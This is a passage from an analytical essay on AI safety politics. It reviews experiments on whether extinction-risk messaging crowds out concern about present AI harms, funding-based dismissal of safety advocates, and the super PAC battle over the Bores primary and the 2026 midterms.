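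A mass campaign about extinction might also draw attention away from the harm AI already does. This would give "ethicists" a reason to resent "doomers" and could divide the broad coalition McCoy wants.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they judged how likely and how serious the outcomes would be, and in the third they judged all three.

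The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

In the second experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered ratings of the severity of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of 10. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so the result was probably a fluke. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction.

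These experiments don't show how lawmakers behave. The participants were members of the public filling in online surveys, and they could worry more about one danger without worrying less about another. A congressional committee can hold only so many hearings, and an aide who spends a week on loss of control can't spend the same week on biased hiring software. Extinction warnings could therefore change which bills get written even if everyone stays as concerned about present harms as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

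The experiments also didn't measure whether readers trusted the people giving the warnings. But they do indicate that voters who hear about extinction are unlikely to stop caring about scams, bias or jobs, which weakens one objection to speaking openly about it.

### Discounting advice because of its funders

Leicht wrote in 2025 that senior Trump administration officials were watching where AI safety money came from and "readily dismissing" much of the advice they could link to the field's main funders. This would be a serious loss of credibility that politeness wouldn't prevent, but he names no official and gives no example.

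The closest thing to an official's own testimony comes from a former Biden official, who told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil", meaning effective altruists, while people in Silicon Valley place them "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", the left-wing senator. The official was anonymous and exaggerating for effect, and described a bad reputation rather than a decision to ignore anyone's advice. The House Science Committee leaders who criticised AI safety research in 2023 objected to its quality, not to who had funded it.

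Industry figures make the charge more openly. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to tell the public about AI risks as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, is a major backer of the super PAC network that opposes strict AI rules, so he has an interest in discrediting the other side.

The charge has some basis, because a few donors pay for much of AI safety advocacy. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has pointed out that outsiders struggle to trust the field's stated motives when its actions often look like deliberate power-seeking. Being open about funding would at least prevent opponents from turning hidden donations into a scandal.

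Accusations of astroturfing should matter less when politicians can check public opinion for themselves. NBC, Quinnipiac and Gallup all run polls on AI, so politicians don't need PauseAI to tell them that voters dislike it. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities, and much of the resistance to them has come from local residents with no connection to AI safety donors. By late 2026, a lawmaker would have found it hard to believe that a few rich donors had invented the public's unease, but could still reasonably have doubted that the public wanted a particular bill.

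### The super PACs

Leading the Future, a network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and other investors and AI executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has the largest AI election fund. By spring 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer.

Public First, a network with ties to Americans for Responsible Innovation, is on the other side and supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, one of the network's groups. Each side has had an AI company, or a senior executive of one, as a major donor, so this is only partly a contest between the AI industry and its critics.

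The two networks spent heavily on opposite sides of the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Public First backed Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future opposed him. Leicht writes that even $19 million couldn't win the race for Bores. The nomination went to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite from the start.

The race is a clear example of counter-mobilisation, because industry donors went after a legislator who had written a safety law, but it isn't good evidence of backlash. Bores might have lost by more without the money, and the fight made him nationally known. Leading the Future, which opposed him, can't easily claim credit for his loss because he was already behind. Both sides spent huge sums, so it is hard to tell from the result what either of them achieved.

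The people who ran the safety side's campaign have a reasonable defence. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, has a reputation for being able to end the careers of candidates its donors dislike. If nobody had spent money supporting Bores, Leading the Future might have gained the same reputation for little money, and legislators elsewhere might have decided that writing an AI safety bill was too dangerous.

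### Did the money make candidates avoid AI?

Leicht thinks the spending frightened politicians in a different way, by turning every race that received AI money into a contest about AI. He says that congressional leaders encouraged members not to take a position, and that some candidates refused to discuss AI policy at all. If he's right, advocates' donations did harm even where their candidate gained votes, because politicians who might have become allies kept quiet.

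He doesn't name the leaders or the candidates, and much of what happened after the June primary doesn't fit the claim. Within about a month, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, and by September members of both parties were pressing for faster action. Sanders proposed his ban on superintelligence less than two months before the midterms. The NBC exit poll suggests that voters had heard about the subject.

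None of this disproves the claim, though. The July break-ins gave politicians a new reason to speak, which may have outweighed any fear of super PACs. Members who introduce AI bills also tend to be specialists or to hold safe seats. The people most likely to stay silent are challengers and incumbents in close races, who could lose if they attract several million dollars of hostile advertising. Their silence would be hard to distinguish from a lack of interest. The money probably deterred some cautious candidates from speaking about AI, but it probably didn't keep the issue out of the campaign.

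The November results don't settle the question, because Democrats won both chambers and candidates in close races tend to win or lose with their party. A super PAC can also make its record look better by backing people who would have won anyway.

Much more money may be coming, because Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public, and many of them care about AI safety. He wants them to spread their donations across many separate groups, including some that Republicans would trust, because opponents can easily campaign against a small cluster of similar organisations. A populist on the left may refuse to deal with a group funded by people from AI companies, and a Republican may refuse to deal with one that has roots in the Democratic establishment.

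Leicht's opponents in the AI safety coalition think that one well-funded network with a single strategy has a better chance of beating the industry. They also doubt that any Democrat can build a majority for an AI law if labour unions and child safety groups, whose support Leicht is willing to risk, oppose it. The Bores race partly supports Leicht's view, since one network spent an enormous sum on one contest and lost. But it was a single primary against a strong favourite, and twenty groups sharing the same money might also have lost their contests.
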